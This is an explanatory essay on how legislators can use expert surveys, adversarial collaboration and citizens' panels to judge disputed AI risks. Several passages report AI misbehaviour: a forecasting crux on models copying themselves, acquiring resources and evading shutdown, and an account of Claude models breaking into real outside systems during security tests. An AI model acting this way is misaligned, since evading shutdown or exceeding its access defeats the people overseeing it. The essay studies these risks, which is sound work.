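Economists' forecasts for AI range from a slight rise in productivity to explosive growth. In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that economists mostly disagree about how capable AI will become, and much less about what capable AI would do to the economy. If he is right, a finance committee should question computer scientists before economists.

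Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, designed a survey that could test this. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists to forecast economic growth, employment and inequality, first with no assumption about AI and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. The economists also said how likely each scenario was. The median economist expected annual US growth of 2.5% in the years to 2030 with no assumption about AI, and 3.3% if progress was rapid.

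The researchers then split the variance in the growth forecasts into four parts:

| Source of variance in forecasts of growth to 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

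Almost all the disagreement was therefore about what AI would do to the economy. The same was true of forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, where disagreement about AI's effects made up 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about AI progress 0.2%. In their written reasons, economists who expected little extra growth often pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity.

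The study probably understates disagreement about AI itself. Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios for the calculation. The economists differed widely about the slow scenario: a quarter gave it a probability of about 17% or lower, and a quarter gave it 60% or higher. Merging the scenarios meant that some of this disagreement was counted as disagreement about the economy. The researchers also acknowledge that two economists could imagine different levels of AI for the same scenario. The result still gives a committee a good reason to ask economists how quickly businesses will adopt AI, not just when AGI will arrive.

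### Using the numbers in a legislature

Surveys like these show legislators what many experts thought at a given date and how much they disagreed. Before relying on one, a legislator's staff should find out who was asked and who answered. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts for a survey that took eight hours on average, and only 147 finished it. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, but nobody can adjust for the opinions of people who never replied. LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave very similar forecasts, so a balance of professions may matter less than a balance of views about the risk. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report, also helped fund LEAP and the economists' study, so the three are less independent than they appear.

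Staff should also read the experts' reasons. In a February 2026 blog post, the Forecasting Research Institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group about AI forecasting because they expected AI to beat their own score on a test called ForecastBench by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says the post left out the next passage of the full report, which explained that many forecasters thought the test favoured AI, partly because it included many questions about weather and finance and gave AI systems repeated attempts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in playing down their predicted defeat, but the missing passage does change what the date means, since AI could win on this test without being better at forecasting in general.

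Even people who give the same number may disagree about nearly everything behind it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes forecasters who gave similar answers about AI companies' growth, some because they saw a bubble and others because they expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff. A regulator would need to prepare for very different problems depending on which of them was right. (The same post reports that an AI system scored 33% on hard programming problems soon after the median expert had predicted 14% for 2026.)

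A committee that commissions its own panel could avoid some of these problems. It could let both sceptics and worried researchers nominate members, and have people from each side test the questions before the panel answers them. It could ask for important probabilities in two formats and publish every answer with the member's reasons.

A decision maker would still have to decide how to act on the forecasts. In the economists' study, the public's forecasts of growth and employment differed only slightly from the economists'. Yet 57% of the public wanted the government to guarantee a job to anyone who wants one, compared with 14% of the economists.

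## Making opponents agree on what would change their minds

A legislator can learn from a survey that one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and another at 0.1%, but not what evidence would change either estimate. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents run a joint study and agree in advance which tests or questions bear on their dispute. That agreement makes it much harder for a disappointed side to say later that the test never mattered.

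The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration as an alternative to the usual exchange of critical articles, in which each side runs its own experiments and then attacks the other's. He did not expect the method to convert either side, because "people don't change their minds," as he said in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*.

### Kahneman's dispute with Hertwig

Kahneman's best-known example began with a puzzle about a fictional woman, Linda. After reading that she is outspoken and cares about social justice, many people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake a conjunction effect. It is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig claimed that the effect disappears when people instead estimate frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda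 are bank tellers. He also thought that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as meaning all the bank tellers plus all the feminists.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tested these claims together in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, with Mellers as the arbiter. Hertwig proposed two clearer phrases, "and are" and "who are". Kahneman accepted Hertwig's prediction for "who are" but disputed the one for "and are". Whichever phrase they used, asking for frequencies did not remove the effect by itself. But when they removed the unrelated filler items from the list, the effect disappeared with Hertwig's phrases. Each man had been partly right, and they still interpreted the findings differently. FORRT's entry on the paper in a register of replications lists one later attempt, with mixed results. It found the effect for Linda and no support for the idea that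 ambiguous wording explains it, but no effect for a second character, James.

The three researchers also suggested rules for other disputes. In outline:

1. The opponents find an arbiter whom both sides accept.
2. They design a first study together. Each says which results would change their mind, at least a little, and how they would explain an unwelcome one. The arbiter writes this down.
3. Everyone accepts that the first study will probably be inconclusive, and each side may propose another.
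4. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate.

Much of the arbiter's job is holding people to what they said earlier. The arbiter does not rule on who is right, unlike the scientists in Kantrowitz's science court. Designing a fair experiment takes expertise, but a legislator's staff could compare an expert's written prediction with that expert's explanation two years later.

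The researchers believed their method was new. An *Erratum* (2001) corrected this after Edwin Locke told them he had already done something similar with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

Participants in adversarial collaborations generally seem to learn something without giving up their theories. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. Of these scholars, 34% said they had changed their views, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One thought that people rarely change their minds but do open them "a little wider". These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

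### A test of two theories of consciousness

The most ambitious recent collaboration concerned how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network including the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Integrated information theory links consciousness to how fully a system's parts form a unified whole, and its supporters locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain.

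Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published rival predictions from two theories of consciousness before the results came out, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Leading supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers had agreed what would count as a pass or a fail. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared as well as when it appeared. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while the picture was in view.

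Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on the measurements, the study recorded brain activity in 256 people using three methods, and neither central prediction was fully confirmed. The prefrontal burst was missing when pictures disappeared. Weak instruments probably don't explain this, since the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the pictures appeared. The sustained synchronisation at the back of the brain was also missing.

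The researchers did not declare a winner, and supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data. Neither camp gave up, and prominent supporters of both theories co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which describes further tests planned in monkeys and mice. Even so, someone with no training in neuroscience can now see that a specific, published prediction of each theory failed.

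A failed prediction matters more the more central it was to the theory. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from another collaboration on consciousness, warns that researchers looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction may end up testing a side issue. Opponents can therefore protect their main claims by agreeing to test only minor ones.

A smaller project did bring the two sides closer. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues studied why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where they live. Language models extracted and organised each camp's claims and drafted possible experiments, which the researchers refined. Two experiments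 showed that people do overestimate more in that case, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The researchers did not compare this with a collaboration without AI, so the study does not show that AI brought the camps closer. It probably helped that a quick experiment could answer their question, which is not possible for questions about human extinction.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

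The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the LEAP panel, tried the method on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the institute's 2022 tournament had not changed the forecasts of specialists or superforecasters much. Some critics blamed shallow engagement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the 2023 attempt, which was smaller and more intensive, with 22 people.

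The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organisers expected the 11 members of the concerned group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They found these members by starting with recommendations from Open Philanthropy staff, then searching more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

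Open Philanthropy also paid for the study. Its staff recommended reading for the sceptics, who were asked to start with a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, one of the organisation's founders. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The organisers had good reason to give the sceptics this material, since critics had said that superforecasters did not know the case for concern. But no comparable organisation on the sceptics' side chose reading for the concerned group.

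Participants worked for eight weeks and were paid hourly for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The participants then spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

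The study defined an existential catastrophe more narrowly than Carlsmith did. Under its definition, either humanity goes extinct or, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
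| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group may have been less swayed by arguments than the first two rows suggest. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the political response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public had started to pay attention. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of the historical evidence on how often other species died out after humans arrived.

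### Four explanations for the disagreement

One of the organisers' four possible explanations for the disagreement was that the groups had not understood each other. This now looks unlikely to be the main reason, because each side could summarise most of the other's best arguments. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission is significant because the sceptics' own first argument was that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

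Different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the gap between the groups. The researchers looked for events that would narrow the gap, and the best one they found closed only about 5% of it.

*Different expectations about the longer term* explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought very capable AI would probably arrive this century, and both saw a large chance that it would eventually do great harm. The concerned group put most of that chance before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over a thousand years. The sceptics expected some important tasks to still need people, and thought physical abilities would lag behind mental ones. They also thought it would be hard to kill everyone, and saw no strong reason to think AI would acquire goals that required it.

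Finally, the groups had *different habits of reasoning*. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something much smarter.

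### How much an answer is worth

To compare possible cruxes, the researchers needed to measure how much an answer would change someone's estimate. Suppose a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. They see a 30% chance that some event will happen by 2030, and they say that it would raise their estimate to 30%. Today's estimate must equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities. If x is the estimate they will hold if the event doesn't happen, then:

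0.20 = 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × x

x = (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.70 ≈ 0.157

Their estimate must therefore fall to about 15.7% if the event does not happen. An expert who would be alarmed by the event but not at all reassured by its absence contradicts themselves, and a legislator can point this out without knowing anything about AI.

The *value of information* of a question is how much a person expects its answer to change their estimate. In this example, there is a 30% chance of a rise of 10 percentage points and a 70% chance of a fall of 4.3, so the average change is 6 points. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic measure instead, because they think that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. For a new estimate p and an old estimate q, the size of the change is:

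D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

value of information = 0.30 × D(0.30, 0.20) + 0.70 × D(0.157, 0.20) ≈ 0.013

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth about 0.50 on this scale, so the question provides around 2.5% as much information. (The researchers used base-10 logarithms, which give smaller values but the same percentage.) No question with an answer due by 2030 did better for the median member of either group. Individuals' own favourite questions did somewhat better, with a median of about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

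Events that could change someone's mind a lot often scored low because the person thought they were very unlikely. The median sceptic's estimate would have risen from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but they gave this only a 0.25% chance. Some popular questions scored zero for the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before companies deploy AI.

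The most informative question for each group was whether experts of its own kind would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. The median sceptic's estimate would not change. Sceptics cared more about whether the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%. The participants probably saw such changes as signs of new evidence, and did not mean to copy their colleagues. But a legislator who hopes that one respected figure's change of mind will settle the dispute should first check which side respects that figure.

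### The best crux

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively and evade attempts to shut them down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

The researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, which gave 121 pairs, and worked out how the answer would change each pair's disagreement. The pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases Blake and Yael, gave these forecasts:

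| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the evaluators find all three abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If the evaluators find the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than before. They are expected to converge only because both think a negative result is more likely, and that result would reassure Yael. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, the question closes 5.35% of the gap. The researchers translate this into 1.2 percentage points, although a simple weighted average of the last two gaps gives about 1.0.

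People on the same side also disagreed about what a positive result would mean. Some concerned participants would become more worried because dangerous AI had arrived early, while others would become less worried because the tests had detected it in time.

The wording also leaves room for dispute. The abilities must appear in real conditions or a close simulation, but the evaluators decide what counts as effective. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong pointed out that one version of the shutdown requirement would be much harder to meet than the other criteria, because advanced models need specialised hardware and moving one to new servers could take a team of engineers.

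### What happened by late 2026

Evidence published in 2026 is relevant to parts of this question but does not meet its criteria. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four security tests in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Breaking into computers is one way to acquire resources, but the incidents do not establish that the models could plan their own replication or evade a determined attempt to shut them down.

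In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. This falls far short of a finding that the models have all three abilities in the crux. But METR was not confident that a higher risk would have been detected. Yael's forecast falls if evaluators find nothing by 2030, but how far it should fall depends on whether their tests could have found something.

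Another of the study's questions appears to be settled already. Participants forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. According to Understanding AI, in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list. Under the study's rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers formally decides how the question resolves.

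The sceptics' forecasts suggest that such a result would barely change their minds, although a legislator might expect it to. The median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved one of these problems and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's medians were 20% if AI solved one and about 24% if it did not, so that group saw a solution as slightly reassuring, if anything. Both groups recorded these forecasts in 2023, so neither can now easily present the proof as the evidence it was waiting for.

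### Did the method fail?

If the Forecasting Research Institute's project aimed to produce agreement, it failed. One reader of the institute's post thought this counted particularly against the side concerned about AI risk. He shared the common distrust of long arguments about the future, and thought an argument that cannot persuade smart people with good forecasting records probably deserves that distrust. He added that the sceptics had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2 or 3%, whereas people who work on AI safety may see themselves as among the most important people in history.

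The point about asymmetric motives is fair, but the sceptics' arguments didn't move the other side much either. The sceptics' records also come mostly from questions that resolved within two years. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and they note that if a single question could have settled most of the dispute, the two sides would probably have disagreed less to begin with.

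The study did not produce agreement, but it was still useful for a legislator. It weakened two reasonable explanations of the dispute, that the sceptics just needed to read the arguments and that the two sides disagreed about the next few years of progress. It also found that many sceptics were concerned about AI. One said that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

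A legislator may be able to get a similar map with less effort. Koçak and colleagues argue that their analysis of podcast interviews gives bystanders much the same picture without months of meetings, and that helping observers understand a dispute is a different task from reconciling the people in it. Both projects found that the disagreement was mostly about causes and forecasts, and less about moral conflict. But the podcast guests never had to say how much a given event would change their minds, and the language-model analysis sometimes relied on guesses about their premises. The forecasters gave their own numbers and could object to the organisers' account of their views.

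Those numbers are fragile. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two growing disasters, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent an hour, it was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. People may also be bad at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but several later lowered them during the project because of political attention to AI. With only 11 people on each side, the researchers could not reliably rank most of the questions.

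A committee could still use the basic exercise. Before a hearing, it could ask each expert to name an event that might happen within two years, give its probability, and state what they would believe if it happened and if it did not. Staff could check the arithmetic with the equation above and keep the answers for the next hearing. A legislature could also write an agreed event into law as a trigger for action.

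However, the committee should not let one side set the criteria alone. In the 2023 study, Open Philanthropy's researchers would help decide which evaluators counted and whether AI had caused a catastrophe, although the organisation had paid for the project and recommended many of the concerned participants. The concerned team would also choose the judges for a question about whether someone had solved the alignment problem in principle. If those judges said yes, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

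## Putting the question to a panel of citizens

In the 2023 study of AI risk, people close to the concerned side were due to rule on several of the questions. One way to find judges with no stake in the answer is to choose them by lottery. A *deliberative panel* is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, question experts and report their conclusions. Hardly any of its members will work for an AI company or have built a career on warning about AI.

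Panel members also have more time than most legislators. García Martínez had 45 minutes with each parliamentarian she briefed, while a panel usually meets for two to five days. If a witness mentions instrumental convergence, members can ask what it means, test their understanding on one another and return the next morning with an objection. Panels might also help with Levy's problem, that people come to trust new sources only through institutions they already trust. Someone who dismisses universities and newspapers may still listen to two dozen ordinary voters who spent days on the question.

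But the lottery selects only the panel. People outside the panel write the briefing and pick most of the witnesses, and members may not notice if the case they hear is one-sided.

### How four kinds of panel work

Ned Crosby, an American political scientist, devised the *citizens' jury* in the early 1970s. It resembles a trial. A sponsor sets a question, witnesses with different views give evidence, and the jurors question them and write recommendations. *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future* describes how researchers in Brussels used a citizens' jury to examine an imagined AI system that would share out electricity during a brownout.

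The Danish Board of Technology, which advised the Danish parliament, held its first *consensus conference* in 1987. At such a conference, about 14 citizens spend two weekends reading introductory material and writing the questions they want answered. They then question experts in public for a day or two and write a report. The experts may correct factual errors in the report but can't change its conclusions. After the 1987 conference, on gene technology, parliament kept genetically modified animals out of the first state biotechnology research programme.

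James Fishkin, now at Stanford, proposed the *deliberative poll* in 1988 to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue. A representative sample fills in a questionnaire, reads arguments for and against, discusses them in small groups and questions competing experts. Participants then answer the questionnaire again, without having to reach agreement.

According to the Scholars Strategy Network, the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review brings together 20 to 24 randomly selected citizens for three to five days to examine an upcoming statewide ballot measure. They write a one-page statement, which the state prints in the official pamphlet that goes to every registered voter.

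| Panel | Who sets the question | Who writes the briefing | Who picks the witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | The sponsor | The organisers | The organisers, often with an advisory group |
| Consensus conference | The organisers choose the topic and the citizens write the questions | The organisers | The citizens, from the organisers' list |
| Deliberative poll | The sponsor and organisers | The organisers, with an advisory committee to check it | The organisers and the committee |
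| Oregon review | The ballot measure | Mainly the campaigns for and against | The campaigns, plus independent experts whom the organisers invite |

The Danish rules protect citizens best against a narrow choice of witnesses, though citizens will find it hard to request experts they have never heard of. Oregon's rules depend on two organised campaigns that want to expose each other's mistakes, as in a lawsuit. AI risk has advocates on both sides, but a legislature would have to decide who speaks for each.

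### What panel members and voters learn

In one of the largest deliberative polls on AI, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave over a weekend in October 2023 (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Meta sponsored the event and chose the countries. Participants answered factual questions before and after, and the table gives the share who answered correctly.

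| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a chatbot "hallucination" is | 25.3% → 32.7% | 39.5% → 60.0% | 29.1% → 45.5% | 34.0% → 49.6% |
| How chatbots work | 38.2% → 36.5% | 43.9% → 49.4% | 40.5% → 46.8% | 29.5% → 37.3% |
| What data language models train on | 22.9% → 27.3% | 27.7% → 41.3% | 12.9% → 21.2% | 19.5% → 24.4% |

Most of these gains are respectable for a weekend. On questions with a single right answer, "don't know" answers fell as correct answers rose, so people seem to have learned new things more than they corrected false beliefs. But after two days, in every country, fewer than half the participants could pick the right description of how a chatbot works. A panel on catastrophic risk would need to understand much more than that, because the argument that AI could escape human control starts with how developers train these systems.

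The forum also had a control group of 1,108 people who only filled in the surveys. This makes the evidence stronger than a simple before-and-after study, but the comparison is imperfect because only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part. In Germany, participants already differed slightly from the controls on 13 of 36 policy proposals before the event.

Researchers have better evidence on people who read a panel's conclusions without attending. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* describes an online experiment in which reading one panel's statement on a ballot measure changed voters' knowledge, how they weighed competing values and how they planned to vote. A phone survey gave more mixed results. The measure, which set longer minimum sentences for some repeat offenders, passed with 57% of the vote, although 21 of the 24 panellists opposed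 it.

Two more panels met in 2012, one on a tax reform and the other on private casinos. A majority of Oregon voters heard about the process, and about two-thirds of those who read the statements found them helpful, according to *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections* (2016). Democracy Fund reports that in an experiment on the tax measure, voters who read the panel's statement did better on a ten-question test than voters who read a similar amount of paid campaign arguments or the official explanations.

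*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments on 13 such reviews, with 10,872 registered voters and 82 factual claims. Reading a panel's statement improved voters' knowledge, and there was little sign that they accepted only the claims that suited their side. This is encouraging after Kahan's experiment, in which people judged climate experts by their conclusions. However, the effect was stronger among people who already had more faith in deliberation, so a panel may do least for the voters who are hardest to reach. The findings also cover only claims that the researchers could check, and nobody can yet check whether AI will disempower humanity.

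### When discussion changes little, or goes wrong

In 2010 Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues published an experiment from a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut. Half the participants first discussed an airport expansion and the other half first discussed how towns might share tax revenue, so the researchers could isolate the effect of discussing each issue. Discussion changed opinions considerably on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, but only slightly on the airport, a well-known local dispute. A panel on AI may therefore change its members' opinions more now than it would after years of partisan argument.

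Discussion can also make people more extreme. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss subjects such as climate change in groups from their own city. Most groups ended up more extreme and more uniform than they began. These groups had no opposing experts, and their members mostly agreed from the start, so the study shows what can go wrong when a panel is badly composed.

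Some members may also say much more than others. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker asked 94 groups of five to decide how to redistribute income. In groups that decided by majority vote, women who were outnumbered spoke much less than their equal share. Requiring a unanimous decision removed this gap.

Well-run panels seem to avoid the worst of this. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues examined more than 2,600 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls, and found no regular tendency for groups to polarise or to move towards the views of their more privileged members. Fishkin invented deliberative polling and has an interest in its reputation, but the sample is large. In Meta's forum, software managed the speaking queue and encouraged quiet participants to speak. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes such automated moderators as a way to include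 far more people than organisers could afford to bring together in person.

None of these safeguards stops a panel from relying too heavily on its witnesses.

### The Swiss assembly

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days over two weekends discussing AI in Lausanne. The AI centre of EPFL, a federal technical university, organised the event with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers sent a questionnaire to 7,000 random addresses and received 734 replies. Of the respondents, 177 were willing and available to attend, and a weighted draw picked the final 40 from this group. The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and slightly less right-wing. The draw partly corrected for this, but it could only choose from the 2.5% of people contacted who had volunteered.

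Of the survey's 734 respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% for job losses and 65% for privacy. Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, and about 21% of their choices went to preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI.

Yet none of the assembly's 20 proposals addresses catastrophic risk. Members asked for a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, stronger copyright and a task force on cybercrime. They came closest to the subject in the preamble, where they called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own.

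The choice of witnesses may be one reason. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the introduction on the first day and spoke again on the second. The published programme also lists Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ and two members of the Swiss parliament, who discussed subjects such as digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. It lists nobody who came to argue that AI could or could not escape human control. But the members chose their five priority issues themselves, and they may have preferred problems that a Swiss government can act on.

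The assembly also asked for lasting public funding for AI research and listed EPFL among the institutions that should receive it. Members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and ended more favourable to AI than they began. They evidently felt fairly treated, but they could not know what different witnesses would have told them. The centre that supplied the main expert also belongs to an institution that would benefit from one of their recommendations.

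### National and international panels

Larger panels have also concentrated on everyday uses of AI. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 more from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help decide who gets a job, medical care or housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists consumer rights and companies' legal responsibilities among the topics. The law covers predictive systems, not generative AI, so losing control of more advanced systems was well outside the agenda.

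A forum a month later came somewhat closer. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, with support from six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as asking the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. Agents that act with little supervision are the second step in the argument for loss of control, but the forum's main findings concern protecting individual users. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing, and some also served as expert witnesses.

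Companies have obvious reasons to prefer such topics. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* points out that when AI companies run public consultations, they set the agenda, often leave out key questions and don't have to follow the results.

Governments could set a broader agenda. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in June 2026, though the party's account stresses the effects on education, healthcare and public services. Connected by Data has suggested that citizens could review the scientific reports prepared for AI summits, which would let them consider contested risks directly.

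The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She proposes consulting hundreds of millions of people through the chatbots they already use, then holding online discussions, followed by national assemblies and a global one. She concedes that chatbot users are not representative of humanity and that the models summarising their answers may flatten moral differences. Her plan would also begin by asking AI companies to run the process, the arrangement DemNext criticises. She presents it as the only option fast enough if little time is left.

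### An evening with an author

In their Harvard survey, Kestin and Soares put the question of extinction to a lay audience. People chose to come, so the audience wasn't a panel. Soares spoke on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

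Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. These estimates apply only if companies are largely unimpeded, so they don't account for regulation a legislator might be considering.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
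|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The event had less effect on the views of people who had already heard more about the subject. The fall among experts could easily be chance, because there were so few of them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. It is just as likely that experts had already heard the whole discussion.

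Newcomers' confidence also rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares read the link between higher confidence and changed estimates as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. A legislator should find it less reassuring, because people who had known little an hour earlier became considerably surer of their answers after hearing one advocate and one moderator.

By contrast, participants in Meta's forum left with a better opinion of AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose in all four countries, from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. People can think without contradiction that AI is useful today and may be disastrous later, and the events differed in almost every other way. Still, opinion moved towards the organisers' apparent outlook at Meta's forum and at EPFL, and towards the speaker's at Harvard. A government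 could test the organisers' influence by giving two panels the same question, with briefings and witnesses chosen by opposing camps. If both panels reached similar conclusions, legislators could be more confident that the organisers had not decided the result.

### Values for citizens, diagnosis for specialists

One response is to give panels only questions that don't need technical expertise. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that citizens are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept. They could also set limits on emergency powers in advance, and later review whether officials respected them. But they should not diagnose a technical incident, because that takes speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share.

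This division has much in its favor, since an AI researcher has no special authority on whether a faster cure for cancer is worth a small chance of disaster, and people who would bear the risk should have a say. France's citizens' convention on climate, one of Xiyue's examples, used a similar division in 2019 and 2020. The government gave 150 citizens the target of cutting emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 and asked them for fair ways to meet it.

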